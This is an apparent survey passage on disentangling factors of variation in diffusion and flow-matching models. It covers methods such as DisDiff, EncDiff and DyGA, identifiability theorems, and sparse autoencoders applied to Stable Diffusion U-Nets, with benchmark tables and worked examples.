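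### Matching the codes to a prior

Wang, Schiff and colleagues (2023), in *InfoDiffusion*, add a prior to the diffusion autoencoder, meaning a simple distribution p(z) that the codes z should follow. They want to prevent the denoiser from ignoring the code, and to make it possible to generate images by drawing codes from the prior. Training maximises

L_D + ζ · I(x_0; z) − β · D(q(z), p(z))

Here L_D is a lower bound on the likelihood of the data. The term I is the mutual information between an image and its code, which measures how much you can learn about one from the other. D measures the mismatch between the prior and q(z), the distribution of codes over the whole dataset.

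L_D includes a penalty that pulls each image's code towards the prior, which limits how much information the code can carry. At ζ = 1, the setting in the main experiments, the mutual information term cancels this penalty, leaving only the penalty on the overall mismatch, with weight λ.

On Shapes3D, the original diffusion autoencoder, which has no such penalty, had a DCI score of 0.196. The score was 0.342 with λ = 0.01 but only 0.109 with λ = 0.1. Computing these scores requires labels, so someone without them would have to choose λ another way.

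The objective itself gives little reason to expect separate coordinates. If the prior is a standard normal distribution, rotating all the codes changes neither the mutual information nor the match with the prior. (Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible without assumptions about the model and data, which the next section takes up.)

### One gradient for each factor

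Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *DisDiff*, start from a denoiser that is already trained and split its guidance into parts. By Bayes' rule, the score for images with a particular value of factor c is

∇log p(x_t | z^c) = ∇log p(x_t) + ∇log p(z^c | x_t)

The trained denoiser supplies the first term. A new encoder turns the clean image into N codes of 32 numbers each, and a second new network estimates the last term for each code. Adding the gradients for several codes imposes several factors at once. Using a single gradient can fix one factor, such as the wall colour, and let everything else vary randomly.

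Adding the gradients is exact only if the codes are independent given the noisy sample, and they may not be, even when the factors are independent in the data. For example, if part of a noisy image looks dark, the cause could be a dark object or dim lighting, and evidence for one makes the other less likely.

The reconstruction loss requires all the gradients together to improve the noise prediction. To separate the factors, each training iteration also does the following:

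1. Choose one factor, c.
2. Predict the clean image from the same noisy sample twice, once with the original denoiser and once with the gradient for c added.
3. Encode both predictions and compare their codes with each other and with those of the original image.

An "invariant" loss encourages the codes for all factors except c to be the same in both predictions. A "variant" loss encourages the code for c in the second prediction to match the original image's. Yang and colleagues removed each loss in turn on Shapes3D:

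| Version of DisDiff | FactorVAE score | DCI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 0.902 | 0.723 |
| Without the variant loss | 0.810 | 0.620 |
| Without the invariant loss | 0.782 | 0.538 |
| Without either | 0.653 | 0.414 |
| Both losses also update the encoder | 0.324 | 0.026 |

The invariant loss contributes more than the variant loss, and the method works only if neither loss updates the encoder. Yang and colleagues suggest that the losses would otherwise interfere with reconstruction. Without either loss, the model still reaches a DCI of 0.414, so dividing the code into parts with separate gradients may help by itself.

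DisDiff's losses probably limit it more than its networks do. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) uses DisDiff's encoder and decoder architecture but trains it differently. On Shapes3D and MPI3D, its method scored 8% higher on the FactorVAE metric and 16% to 21% higher on DCI than the next best method in a comparison that included DisDiff.

### One token for each factor

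A year after DisDiff, *Diffusion Model with Cross Attention as an Inductive Bias for Disentanglement* (Yang, Lan and colleagues, 2024) introduced EncDiff, which drops the disentangling losses and trains only on noise prediction. The encoder reduces an image to 20 numbers, and a separate small network expands each number into a vector, or token. The denoiser receives the tokens through cross-attention, just as Stable Diffusion receives the words of a prompt. At each point in the U-Net's feature grid, cross-attention compares the features with every token and takes more information from the tokens that match best.

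Yang and colleagues attribute the separation to cross-attention and to the diffusion process, and tested both on Shapes3D:

| Version of EncDiff | FactorVAE score | DCI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 0.999 ± 0.000 | 0.969 ± 0.030 |
| Adaptive group normalisation instead of cross-attention | 0.911 ± 0.101 | 0.637 ± 0.068 |
| Ordinary decoder instead of diffusion | 0.537 ± 0.074 | 0.178 ± 0.050 |

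Removing diffusion worsened the results the most. But that version also lacked the downsampling half of the U-Net and its skip connections, so the absence of noise may not explain the whole difference.

Their explanation for the role of diffusion is that a very noisy sample carries little information and a cleaner one carries more, so the code has to be useful at many levels of detail. If so, the noise schedule should matter. The average DCI ranged from 0.924 to 0.969 across four schedules, but each schedule's results varied by 0.03 to 0.05 between runs, so this is only weak evidence that the schedule matters.

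Diffusion is not enough without the right code. The original diffusion autoencoder scored only 0.196, while EncDiff scored 0.637 even with the same kind of conditioning. One likely reason is that EncDiff's separate nonlinear networks prevent the free rotation described earlier. If the encoder mixed colour and size across two numbers, no later linear layer could undo the mixing. Yang and colleagues did not test this directly, but DCI fell to 0.900 when they skipped the single numbers and divided the encoder's output straight into vectors.

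Cross-attention does not improve disentanglement in every design. In DisDiff, it reduced DCI from 0.723 to 0.591, possibly because each gradient depends on only one token, so there are no other tokens for attention to weight.

### Later methods and a comparison

A denoiser can restore much of an image from the noisy sample alone, so it may learn to ignore the code early in training, when the code is still unreliable. In *Disentangling Disentangled Representations*, Jun, Park and colleagues (2024) therefore drop some of the U-Net's skip features at random during training so that the denoiser relies more on the code. Their method, DyGA, also clusters each token's values after every pass through the data and moves each value slightly towards the centre of its cluster. This creates a clearer boundary between object colours such as red and blue.

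*Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (Chi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the strongest results on these benchmarks. In flow matching, which is closely related to diffusion, the network learns the velocity that carries a noise sample in a straight line to an image. The paper's model keeps the tokens and cross-attention, and adds a second attention step that divides the predicted velocity at each grid point among the tokens. It also adds a penalty for overlap between the tokens' shares.

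The comparison includes the earlier methods, among them GANSpace, which searches a frozen model. The table gives averages and standard deviations over repeated training runs.

| Method | Cars3D FactorVAE | Cars3D DCI | Shapes3D FactorVAE | Shapes3D DCI | MPI3D FactorVAE | MPI3D DCI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GANSpace | 0.93 ± 0.02 | 0.21 ± 0.03 | 0.79 ± 0.09 | 0.28 ± 0.03 | 0.47 ± 0.04 | 0.23 ± 0.04 |
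| FactorVAE | 0.91 ± 0.05 | 0.16 ± 0.02 | 0.84 ± 0.07 | 0.61 ± 0.10 | 0.15 ± 0.03 | 0.24 ± 0.05 |
| DisDiff | 0.98 ± 0.02 | 0.23 ± 0.02 | 0.90 ± 0.04 | 0.72 ± 0.01 | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 0.34 ± 0.06 |
| EncDiff | 0.77 ± 0.06 | 0.28 ± 0.02 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.97 ± 0.03 | 0.87 ± 0.05 | 0.69 ± 0.04 |
| DyGA | 0.94 ± 0.00 | 0.41 ± 0.01 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.94 ± 0.00 | 0.93 ± 0.00 | 0.63 ± 0.00 |
| Chi and colleagues | 0.98 ± 0.01 | 0.49 ± 0.03 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.98 ± 0.03 | 0.93 ± 0.02 | 0.71 ± 0.02 |

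EncDiff brought the largest improvement on Shapes3D and MPI3D. Results on Shapes3D no longer separate the best methods, and on MPI3D, Chi and colleagues' method beats EncDiff in DCI by less than EncDiff's own variation between runs.

Scores on Cars3D are harder to interpret. The dataset's labels identify the car but not its colour or body shape, and the EncDiff researchers argue that this makes the scores unreliable. Results also depend on the experimental set-up. The FactorVAE method has a FactorVAE score of 0.91 on Cars3D in the table, but *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) reports 0.71 for the same method.

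Chi and colleagues argue that flow matching is a better basis for separating factors than diffusion, but their ablations suggest that other components matter more. Without the overlap penalty, DCI was 0.637 on MPI3D and 0.946 on Shapes3D, slightly below EncDiff on both. Replacing cross-attention with adaptive group normalisation lowered DCI more, to 0.440 and 0.684.

The penalty's success is somewhat surprising. The attention shares are never negative, so two tokens can avoid overlap only by controlling different parts of the picture. Wall colour and floor colour can be separated this way, but an object's colour and shape affect the same pixels. The penalty has a small weight, which may allow the overlap that such factors need.

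Extra tokens can also raise the DCI disentanglement score without making the code simpler, because the score does not penalise encoding the same factor in several tokens. On MPI3D, going from 10 tokens to 30 increased this score from 0.649 to 0.757, but completeness, which measures how concentrated each factor is in a few coordinates, fell from 0.609 to 0.573.

### From rendered shapes to photographs

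Shapes3D is unusually favourable for separating factors because it contains every combination of them equally often, so knowing the wall colour doesn't help predict the object's shape. In photographs, factors are often correlated, most have no fixed list of values, and nobody knows how many there are. A method that relies on the factors being independent could do well on Shapes3D and still merge blond hair with gender in CelebA, where the great majority of blond people are female.

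Tests on CelebA commonly use a measure called TAD. For each attribute that at least one coordinate can detect with an AUROC of 0.75 or more, it takes the difference in AUROC between the best and second-best coordinates. It then adds up these differences. The scores have risen quickly:

| Method | TAD on CelebA (higher is better) |
| --- | --- |
| Diffusion autoencoder | 0.155 |
| InfoDiffusion | 0.299 |
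| DisDiff | 0.305 |
| EncDiff | 0.638 |
| DyGA | 0.905 |
| Chi and colleagues | 0.913 |

Because TAD is a sum, a higher score can mean that a model detects more attributes or that it separates them better. InfoDiffusion's 0.299 came from only three attributes, so the best coordinate for each attribute beat the second best by about 0.1 on average. TAD also excludes any attribute that another attribute predicts too well, which removes some of the correlated attributes that make photographs difficult.

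The DisDiff paper says that its codes for natural images may not be easy for people to interpret, and the EncDiff paper says that getting satisfactory results on complex data is still a challenge.

### Making distances match

*Isometric Representation Learning for Disentangled Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Hahm, Lee and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes the denoiser, without adding an encoder or latent code, so that distances between noisy samples match distances between their bottleneck activations (h-space), up to a constant factor. If distance in h-space reflects meaning, equal steps through the noise should then produce equal changes in meaning.

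Their loss uses the Jacobian J of the map from noisy samples to bottleneck activations. High-dimensional noise vectors all have nearly the same length, so Hahm and colleagues treat the noisy samples as points on a sphere, with a metric G. Let R = JᵀJG⁻¹, which compares lengths before and after the map. The loss is

E[Tr(R²)] / E[Tr(R)]²

where Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If R is diagonal with entries 9 and 0.25, the ratio is 81.06/85.56, or about 0.95. If the entries are equal, it falls to its minimum of 0.5. Random vectors give an estimate of both traces without computing the whole Jacobian. The loss applies only to the noisier half of the steps, where the spherical approximation is most accurate.

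For faces, the main benefit was smoother interpolation. Perceptual path length, which measures how much the image changes over a tiny step along the path between two starting noises, fell from 648 to 455 on CelebA-HQ. Image quality was slightly worse, with the Fréchet Inception Distance rising from 15.89 to 16.18. Using a flat metric instead of the spherical one gave a path length of 619, so the choice of geometry accounts for most of the gain. In one example, fine-tuning removed a woman's face that had appeared partway through the original model's interpolation between two men.

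A measure of how well flat boundaries separate attributes also improved, from 1.91 to 1.51 (lower is better). Hahm and colleagues did not test the method on Shapes3D, Cars3D or MPI3D, so it is hard to compare with EncDiff at separating known factors.

Distances cannot be matched exactly in the 256 × 256 face models, because the noisy image has more dimensions than the bottleneck. Even an exact match would not single out age or pose, since distances alone cannot identify factors. It would also make the singular values of J equal, so the method of Park and colleagues could not rank its directions.

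### Static and changing factors in sequences

Some factors can be separated in video and audio because a speaker's identity stays the same while their expression or words change. *DiffSDA* (Zisling, Naiman and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to train a diffusion autoencoder for sequences. A recurrent network reads the whole sequence and produces a single static code, plus a small dynamic code for each frame. The denoiser restores each frame from its noisy version, the static code and that frame's dynamic code.

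Like EncDiff, DiffSDA uses only a denoising loss. All frames share the static code, so it is unsuitable for storing information about a particular frame. The dynamic codes are too small to repeat much of what the static code already provides.

To test the separation in video, Zisling and colleagues combined the static code of one clip with the dynamic codes of another. They measured how well the result preserved the motion by the distance between corresponding points on the face or body. On CelebV-HQ, a collection of face videos, DiffSDA's error was 6.9, compared with 28.7 and 39.2 for two earlier methods that do not use diffusion. Part of this advantage comes from better reconstruction, since the earlier methods had errors of about 14 and 15 when simply reconstructing a clip, compared with 1.3 for DiffSDA.

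The speech test separates the two questions more clearly. It measures how well each code identifies the speaker, using the error rate at which false matches and missed matches are equally common. An ideal static code would have an error near zero, and an ideal dynamic code would have an error of 50%, which is chance.

| Method | TIMIT, static code | TIMIT, dynamic code | LibriSpeech, static code | LibriSpeech, dynamic code |
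| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DiffSDA | 4.4% | 46.7% | 11.0% | 45.9% |
| DBSE | 3.5% | 34.6% | 16.8% | 22.6% |
| SPYL | 3.4% | 33.2% | 24.9% | 49.8% |

On TIMIT, DiffSDA's static code identifies speakers slightly less well than the other methods' static codes, but its dynamic code contains much less information about the speaker. On time series, its static code best predicts lasting properties, such as the type of intensive care unit a patient is in (64.6% accuracy, against 56.9% for DBSE).

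This training separates only two groups of factors. To find individual factors within the static code, Zisling and colleagues generated 32,768 static codes and applied principal component analysis to them. Components for faces changed apparent gender, skin tone or image blurriness, and a person had to look at the videos to name each component.

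## When the true factors can be recovered from data

EncDiff and DisDiff separated the factors of rendered shapes without labels, although many different codes can describe the same images. Researchers call factors identifiable if any two models that meet the stated assumptions and generate the same data must have the same factors, except for their order and the scale of each one. For example, one model's age factor may be a stretched or reversed version of the other's, but it can't mix age with glasses.

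### Why data alone cannot choose the axes

Suppose that a generator makes faces from two independent standard normal numbers, a for age and g for glasses. Define two new numbers:

p = (a + g)/√2

q = (a − g)/√2

Suppose a generator makes faces from two independent standard normal numbers, a for age and g for glasses. Rotating (a, g) gives a new pair, (p, q). These are also independent standard normal numbers, because a round Gaussian cloud looks the same after a rotation. A second generator can take p and q, work out a and g, and then do exactly what the first one does. Changing p alone alters both age and glasses, but the two generators produce the same faces equally often, so no amount of data could show which pair is the true one.

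If the data are a linear function of independent factors, independent component analysis (ICA) can recover the factors as long as at most one is Gaussian. If the function can be nonlinear, the factors can't be recovered from the data alone, whatever their distribution. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that one can always replace independent factors with others that have the same distribution but each depend on all the originals. Both sets can produce the same data.

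One way to mix independent factors into new independent factors is to convert each to a Gaussian, rotate, and convert back. For example, if two factors are uniform between 0 and 1 and have values of 0.84 and 0.50, their values on a Gaussian scale are 1 and 0. Rotating by 45 degrees gives 0.71 and 0.71, and converting back gives 0.76 and 0.76. The new factors are still uniform and independent.

Hyvärinen and Pajunen constructed false solutions of this kind in 1999. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf, 2022) describes one construction, which rotates each point around a centre by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre. Each ring of points rotates onto itself, so uniformly spread points stay uniformly spread. If the angle falls to zero before the edge, the false solution matches the true one near the edge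 and differs only further inside.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders, using six methods and seven datasets. The random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the method, and they could not pick out the good models without labels. However, *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the theorem ignores any structure in real data that might favour the right solution. EncDiff's success on Shapes3D therefore doesn't contradict the theorem, but it must depend on its architecture and the dataset.

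### What this means for the starting noise

The starting noise x_T is standard Gaussian, so the rotation argument applies to it. One could object that a diffusion model cannot rotate x_T because, as Song and colleagues observed, the data determine the x_T of every image when the scores are perfect and sampling is deterministic.

But a code can be unique without separating the factors. The noising process adds equal noise in every direction, so rotating all the images in the dataset, treated as vectors of pixel values, would rotate their starting noises in the same way. The axes of x_T are the pixel axes. Any other preferred axes must come from how the network responds to different directions, from information beyond the images, or from a person's choice.

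### Labels, time and limits on the map

One remedy is an auxiliary variable, such as a label or the time of an observation, that changes the distribution of the factors. Suppose the faces come in two groups. In the first, age and glasses both have a variance of 1. In the second, the variance of age is 4 and that of glasses is still 1. The mixtures p and q are independent in the first group but have a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 in the second. Only the original factors are independent in both groups. If both variances had risen to 4, the second group would not have helped.

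*Disentangling Continuous-Time Latent Dynamics* (2026) proves a result of this kind for hidden variables that fluctuate randomly over time. Observations under two noise regimes determine the variables, up to order, scale and a constant shift, if the ratio between the two noise levels is different for each variable. With auxiliary information, the map from factors to data can be almost any smooth invertible function, but the information must affect every factor in a sufficiently distinctive way.

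Another remedy is to restrict the map. Buchholz and colleagues compare several classes of map for independent factors, excluding special cases such as several Gaussian ones:

| Map from factors to data | Do the data determine the factors? |
| --- | --- |
| Linear | Yes |
| Conformal (preserves angles) | Yes |
| Orthogonal (the factors' effects are perpendicular) | Only locally |
| Volume-preserving | No |
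| Any smooth invertible map | No |

"Only locally" means that one can't gradually deform the true orthogonal map into a false one while keeping it fixed near the edge, but a false solution far from the true one could still exist. Buchholz and colleagues compare conformal maps to moving a solid and volume-preserving maps to stirring a fluid. With orthogonal maps, the true factors also can't be recovered if the data distribution looks the same in every direction, as Gaussian noise does.

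A weaker goal is to recover only coarse values of the factors. *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* (Barin Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) builds on a theorem about sudden jumps in the density of the factors. Suppose the density of one factor jumps at 0, whatever the values of the others. A smooth invertible map can bend the boundary at 0 but cannot remove it. If we learn a map that straightens all such boundaries into a grid, we can tell which cell each sample belongs to, though not its exact position within the cell. The factors can be correlated, and the method requires no labels.

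Their training criterion, Cliff, rewards steep changes in each coordinate's estimated density at places that don't depend on the other coordinates. It outperformed the baselines on their disentanglement benchmarks. In a diffusion model, one would have to look for these jumps in clean images or codes, since adding Gaussian noise smooths them out.

### When one factor has labels

A speech dataset may identify every speaker but contain no sentence spoken by more than one of them. *Can Diffusion Models Disentangle?* (Wang, Mirza and colleagues, 2025) analyses this kind of partial supervision. In its model, content Z and style G are independent of each other and together determine a clean sample X, apart from a little noise. The style is labelled, and the task is to recover the content.

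The denoiser receives the noisy sample, the style and a learned code Ẑ. Training minimises

denoising error + γ · max(0, I(Ẑ; X) − ρ)

where I(Ẑ; X) is the mutual information between the code and the sample. The second term penalises any amount above ρ, which the theorem sets to roughly the information in the true content. The denoiser already knows the style, so a code that repeated it would waste limited capacity. The theorem concludes that the best code shares almost no information with the style.

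The theorem assumes that the clean sample determines both content and style, and that the scores are smooth. It also requires λ_ψ(λ_z + λ_g) to be close to 1, where λ_ψ limits how fast the sample changes with content or style, and λ_z and λ_g limit how fast content and style, respectively, change with the sample. But this product is at least 2 whenever content and style can vary separately. For example, if a sample is just two numbers, one for content and one for style, all three limits are 1 and the product is 2. As written, the theorem therefore seems to exclude the cases it is about, though a weaker condition may be enough for the proof.

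A code that is independent of style can still fail to isolate the content. Suppose that content and style are each +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability, and the code is their product. This code is independent of the style, and the denoiser can recover the content by multiplying code and style. But changing the style while keeping the code fixed also flips the content. Wang and colleagues call this problem content distortion. To solve it, they compute the code from an altered copy of the sample with the same content but a different style, which requires a way to make such copies.

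They also prove results for a simpler model, in which content and style occupy perpendicular linear subspaces. There, content distortion does not occur, and the best solution recovers both subspaces. For n samples with d dimensions, the squared error of the recovered subspaces is at most a multiple of

√(d⁵ · log³n / n)

This bound assumes infinitely wide two-layer networks. Ignoring the logarithm, doubling d requires 32 times as many samples for the same bound. For a CIFAR-10 image, d is 3,072 and d⁵ is about 3 × 10¹⁷, so the bound guarantees nothing at realistic dataset sizes.

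In experiments on synthetic data from the linear model, the subspace error, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell below 0.1 when there were enough samples and the extra loss, which makes the model rely on the style, was strong enough. The image experiments used a similar loss that trains the denoiser to work without the code. On MNIST, the task was to change the background colour while keeping the digit. The model separated colour from shape when trained with the extra loss, but copied its input when trained without it.

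In a speech test, converting recordings to other voices raised the accuracy of emotion recognition to 97.2%, an improvement of 25.7% over no conversion. This test used an existing voice-conversion model, so it is stronger evidence for the usefulness of such conversion than for the theorem. All these results separate a labelled factor from everything else, but they don't divide the content into factors such as age and pose.

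### Factors with orthogonal effects

Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, use neither labels nor independence. If f is the map from factors z to data, they require that

(∂f/∂z_i) · (∂f/∂z_j) = 0 for every pair of different factors

so small changes to two factors always change the data in perpendicular directions. They also require that all combinations of factor values be possible. More precisely, the factors must have bounded ranges and fill a box, after rescaling each one separately.

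A ball's position on a rectangular field shows why the second assumption is necessary. We can describe the position by its distances along and across the field, or by its distance and direction from the centre. In both descriptions, changing the two quantities moves the ball in orthogonal directions. But every distance along the field occurs with every distance across it, whereas the largest possible distance from the centre depends on the direction. The assumption therefore holds only for the first pair. On a round field it would hold only for the second, except at the centre, where the direction is undefined.

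The proof compares two sets of factors that both meet the assumptions and produce the same data:

1. At every point, the Jacobian of the map between the two sets is a rotation or reflection, with a separate rescaling of each coordinate before and after.
2. Both sets fill a box, so the map takes faces to faces and edges to edges.
3. Along an edge, the rotation can therefore only reorder the factors or reverse their scales.
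4. A further condition extends this conclusion from a corner to the whole box.

The condition in step 4 is easy to miss because it is part of the definition of orthogonal effects. It rules out changes in the rotation that appear only when several factors vary together. For example, the function z₁ · z₂ is zero along both axes but not elsewhere. Simon and colleagues argue that an effect belonging to no single factor would contradict the idea of separate factors. The condition applies to pairs of models, so one can't check it by examining a single model.

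Simon and colleagues present the theorem as a challenge to the claim that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible. The two results are compatible, because Locatello and colleagues put no restriction on the map. Simon and colleagues tested their theorem on 720 normalizing flows (invertible networks), using synthetic data with three, six or nine factors. Ordinary flows fitted the data but did not recover the factors. Flows with a penalty for non-orthogonal effects often recovered them almost perfectly, even when the factors were correlated.

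In another test, removing the part of a variational autoencoder that encourages orthogonal effects lowered the average DCI score on Shapes3D from 0.53 to 0.18. No diffusion model was trained.

### Beards and gender

Park and colleagues found a direction that added a beard to a woman's face and also made her look like a man. Whether the theorem could separate these two factors depends on which combinations of them occur in the data. Simon and colleagues' assumption holds if some combinations are rare, but fails if some never occur.

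Suppose masculinity m and beard size b both run from 0 to 1, but b is never greater than m in the data. The possible values then fill a triangle instead of a square. Replacing b with the ratio b/m gives a square, since the ratio can take any value from 0 to 1 for any positive m. But if m and b have orthogonal effects, m and b/m do not, because raising m with the ratio fixed also enlarges the beard. Neither pair meets both assumptions, so the theorem does not apply to either.

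This example could also explain Park and colleagues' edit. A face at the edge of the triangle already has the largest beard that occurs at its level of masculinity. To enlarge the beard and stay within the data, the edit has to increase masculinity too.

The second assumption can hold if a few women in the data have beards, but there may be too few examples to make use of it. If one woman in 10,000 had a beard, 30,000 photographs of women would include about three with beards. The theorem assumes the model fits the whole distribution exactly, including these rare cases. Blond men in CelebA are less rare, but Wang, Belkin and Wang still needed labels to generate them reliably.

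### Aligning a frozen model with a physical system

Auxiliary information can also help interpret a diffusion model that is already trained. *Contrastive Diffusion Alignment* (Sandilya, Perez and colleagues, 2025) introduced ConDA, a method for sequences such as videos of fluid flow. ConDA uses inversion to turn each frame into a diffusion latent, then trains a small network to map the latents into a space with few dimensions, often fewer than ten. Training pulls together frames with the same auxiliary value, such as the time or the intensity of a facial expression, and pushes apart frames with different values.

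Users edit a sequence in the small space. To map the edit back to the diffusion model's latent space, ConDA takes a weighted average of the latents of nearby training examples, and the sampler produces the frames from that average. The diffusion model does not change.

Sandilya, Liston and Grosenick (2026), in *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations*, ask when the new coordinates match the true state of the system, such as the position and speed of a falling object. Let s be the state, x the diffusion latent and z the new code. Their theorem gives conditions under which

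z_i = φ_i(s_π(i))

where π reorders the coordinates and each φ_i is an invertible function of a single coordinate. The main assumptions are:

- The state determines the latent through a smooth map, and different states give different latents.
- The auxiliary information changes the distribution of the state in enough different ways.
- The contrastive method, and the statistics of the state, meet the conditions of an existing theorem for nonlinear ICA.

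The existing theorem already allows any smooth invertible map from factors to data, so the new one treats the diffusion latent as another set of observations. The argument would work for any representation that preserved the state, and the auxiliary information is what makes the factors identifiable. The first assumption is plausible for simulated videos, but real videos also vary in lighting, background and other ways that would have to be part of the state.

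The researchers tested three versions of ConDA on simulated videos of falling bodies, robots and a small walking robot called Microduck. They measured how well nonlinear regression predicted the true state from the code (R²), and the average correlation between each true coordinate and its matching code coordinate. The table compares the version based on time-contrastive learning (TCL) with iVAE, an earlier autoencoder that also uses auxiliary variables.

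| System | R², ConDA with TCL | Correlation, ConDA with TCL | R², iVAE | Correlation, iVAE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falling bodies | 0.998 | 0.694 | 0.998 | 0.714 |
| Robotics | 1.000 | 0.679 | 1.000 | 0.678 |
| Microduck | 1.000 | 0.628 | 1.000 | 0.626 |

The code contains nearly all the information about the state, but the tests do not show whether each coordinate matches one physical variable. Rotating two independent factors of equal variance by 45 degrees would mix them and still give an R² of 1, with a correlation of 0.71. A correctly separated coordinate can also have a low correlation with its factor, because the theorem allows distortions such as cubing, and a standard normal variable has a correlation of only 0.77 with its own cube.

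A version based on CEBRA had an R² of 0.70 to 0.76, lower than TCL on all three systems. The theorem does not cover CEBRA's training objective, so this is some evidence that the choice of objective matters.

The same study uses the zeros in a Jacobian to work out which state variables influence which others. For the falling bodies, the TCL version recovered this network of influences exactly. That test used the correct number of influences on each variable and aligned the code with the known state, neither of which would be possible for an unknown system. On Microduck, a model built on the code predicted the direction of the robot's response to changed speed commands but underestimated the immediate effect.

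### What this means for PCA and singular vectors

Simon and colleagues suggest that their theorem explains why several methods succeed, including Chen and colleagues' LOCO Edit. But the theorem assumes that the data have factors with orthogonal effects. A singular value decomposition produces orthogonal directions for any Jacobian, whether or not the data have such factors, so finding these directions is not evidence that the theorem applies.

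It also matters whether two directions are orthogonal in activation space or have orthogonal effects, meaning that the changes they cause in the output are perpendicular. In the opening section's two-pixel picture, with pixels 2u + v and u + 2v, steps in u and v are perpendicular, but their effects, (2, 1) and (1, 2), are only 37 degrees apart.

PCA on bottleneck activations mixes correlated factors such as age and glasses. Like Haas and colleagues' projections, it guarantees only that its directions are perpendicular in activation space.

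The singular vectors of a Jacobian are perpendicular input directions whose effects on the output are also perpendicular, but only at the point where the Jacobian is computed and only for the chosen output. Park and colleagues use bottleneck activations as the output, and Chen and colleagues use the predicted clean image. In both cases, the effects on the finished image need not be perpendicular. Even when the true factors have perpendicular effects, their input directions may not be perpendicular, and then singular vectors can't match them all.

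Allen (2026), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, gives exact conditions for singular vectors to correspond to independent factors. For a smooth generator with independent latent variables z_i, the density of the generated data is always a product:

p(x) = Π p_i(z_i) / s_i(z)

where the s_i are the singular values. The terms are independent factors only if the singular vectors follow the same coordinate axes everywhere and each singular value depends only on its own coordinate. If s₁ changes with z₂, for example, the first term depends on both variables.

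Allen shows that a common simplification in variational autoencoders encourages both conditions, but a denoiser's noise-prediction loss contains nothing similar. Park and colleagues found that the directions for different images moved apart during denoising, which also suggests that the first condition fails in diffusion models. However, they measured directions at the bottleneck rather than in the finished image.

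Researchers could test whether attributes have orthogonal effects on images without imposing orthogonality. They could use labelled examples to find a direction for each attribute, apply each direction to the same images, and measure the angles between the resulting changes. Edits to separate parts of an image are always orthogonal, so the test is useful only for attributes that change the same pixels, such as age and gender.

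## Sparse features and circuits in U-Nets and transformers

PCA and singular value decomposition return orthogonal directions, and a d-dimensional space has at most d of them. A network can represent more than d concepts if their directions are only nearly orthogonal, an arrangement called superposition. *One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) cites a lower bound of exp(dε²/8) on the number of unit vectors that can exist with pairwise dot products of at most ε. For d = 1,280, the width of several Stable Diffusion layers, and ε = 0.3 (angles of at least 72 degrees), the bound is about 1.8 million directions.

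Superposition can make features interfere with each other. Suppose three features share a plane, with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first is active, the activation is (1, 0), and its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting negative values to zero gives the right answer. If the first two are active together, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and its dot product with each of their directions is 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are active, they cancel out. Superposition therefore works only when few features are active at once.

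PCA would return two directions for this plane. If the three features are equally common and appear one at a time, the points spread equally in every direction, so even those two would be arbitrary.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the larger set of directions. Skierś and colleagues applied one to gradients, but most researchers apply it to activations. If h is the activation vector at one point of the feature grid, the encoder and decoder are

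s = TopK(ReLU(W_enc · (h − b)))

ĥ = W_dec · s + b

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and TopK keeps only the k largest coefficients. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the columns together form the dictionary. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖². Some versions replace TopK with a penalty on the sum of the coefficients. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) keeps the largest coefficients across a whole batch, so some vectors can use more features than others. Many implementations also add a second loss that uses inactive features to reconstruct the remaining error, because features that never activate would otherwise not be updated.

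Unlike PCA, a sparse dictionary can have more directions than dimensions, and the directions need not be orthogonal. Sparsity also makes training favor some axes over others. An activation that contains one feature needs a single coefficient of 1, but in a dictionary rotated by 45 degrees it needs two coefficients of 0.71, which sum to 1.41. PCA has no such preference, and even with it the features may not match the true factors of the data.

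Surkov and colleagues compared sparse features with principal components and single neurons on a layer just before the U-Net's bottleneck. For each one, they took ten images that activated it strongly and used CLIP to measure how similar the images were to each other. The average similarity was 0.76 for sparse features, 0.66 for the first 50 principal components, 0.65 for single neurons and 0.57 for random images. Images from the same prompt scored 0.89.

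### Dictionaries for the U-Net

*HSpace Sparse Autoencoders* (Ijishakin, Ang and colleagues, 2024) applied sparse autoencoders to h-space. Changing one feature at one timestep was enough to change the image meaningfully.

Surkov and colleagues studied SDXL Turbo, a version of Stable Diffusion XL that can generate an image in one step. They trained a dictionary for each of four transformer blocks, using 384 million vectors per block from 1.5 million prompts. Each vector has 1,280 numbers and each dictionary has 5,120 features. The table shows how much of the variance the dictionaries explain with ten active features, and the role the researchers tentatively assign to each block.

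| Block | Position | Suggested role | Variance explained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| down.2.1 | Before the bottleneck | Composition | 73.7% |
| mid.0 | Bottleneck | Unclear | 58.8% |
| up.0.0 | After the bottleneck | Local details | 64.2% |
| up.0.1 | After the bottleneck | Colour, texture and style | 67.1% |

Surkov and colleagues found that edits at the bottleneck had only subtle effects, but Schaerf found the bottleneck of Stable Diffusion XL to be among its most influential layers. One possible reason for the difference is that Surkov and colleagues edited only what one transformer block adds to the activations, not the activations themselves.

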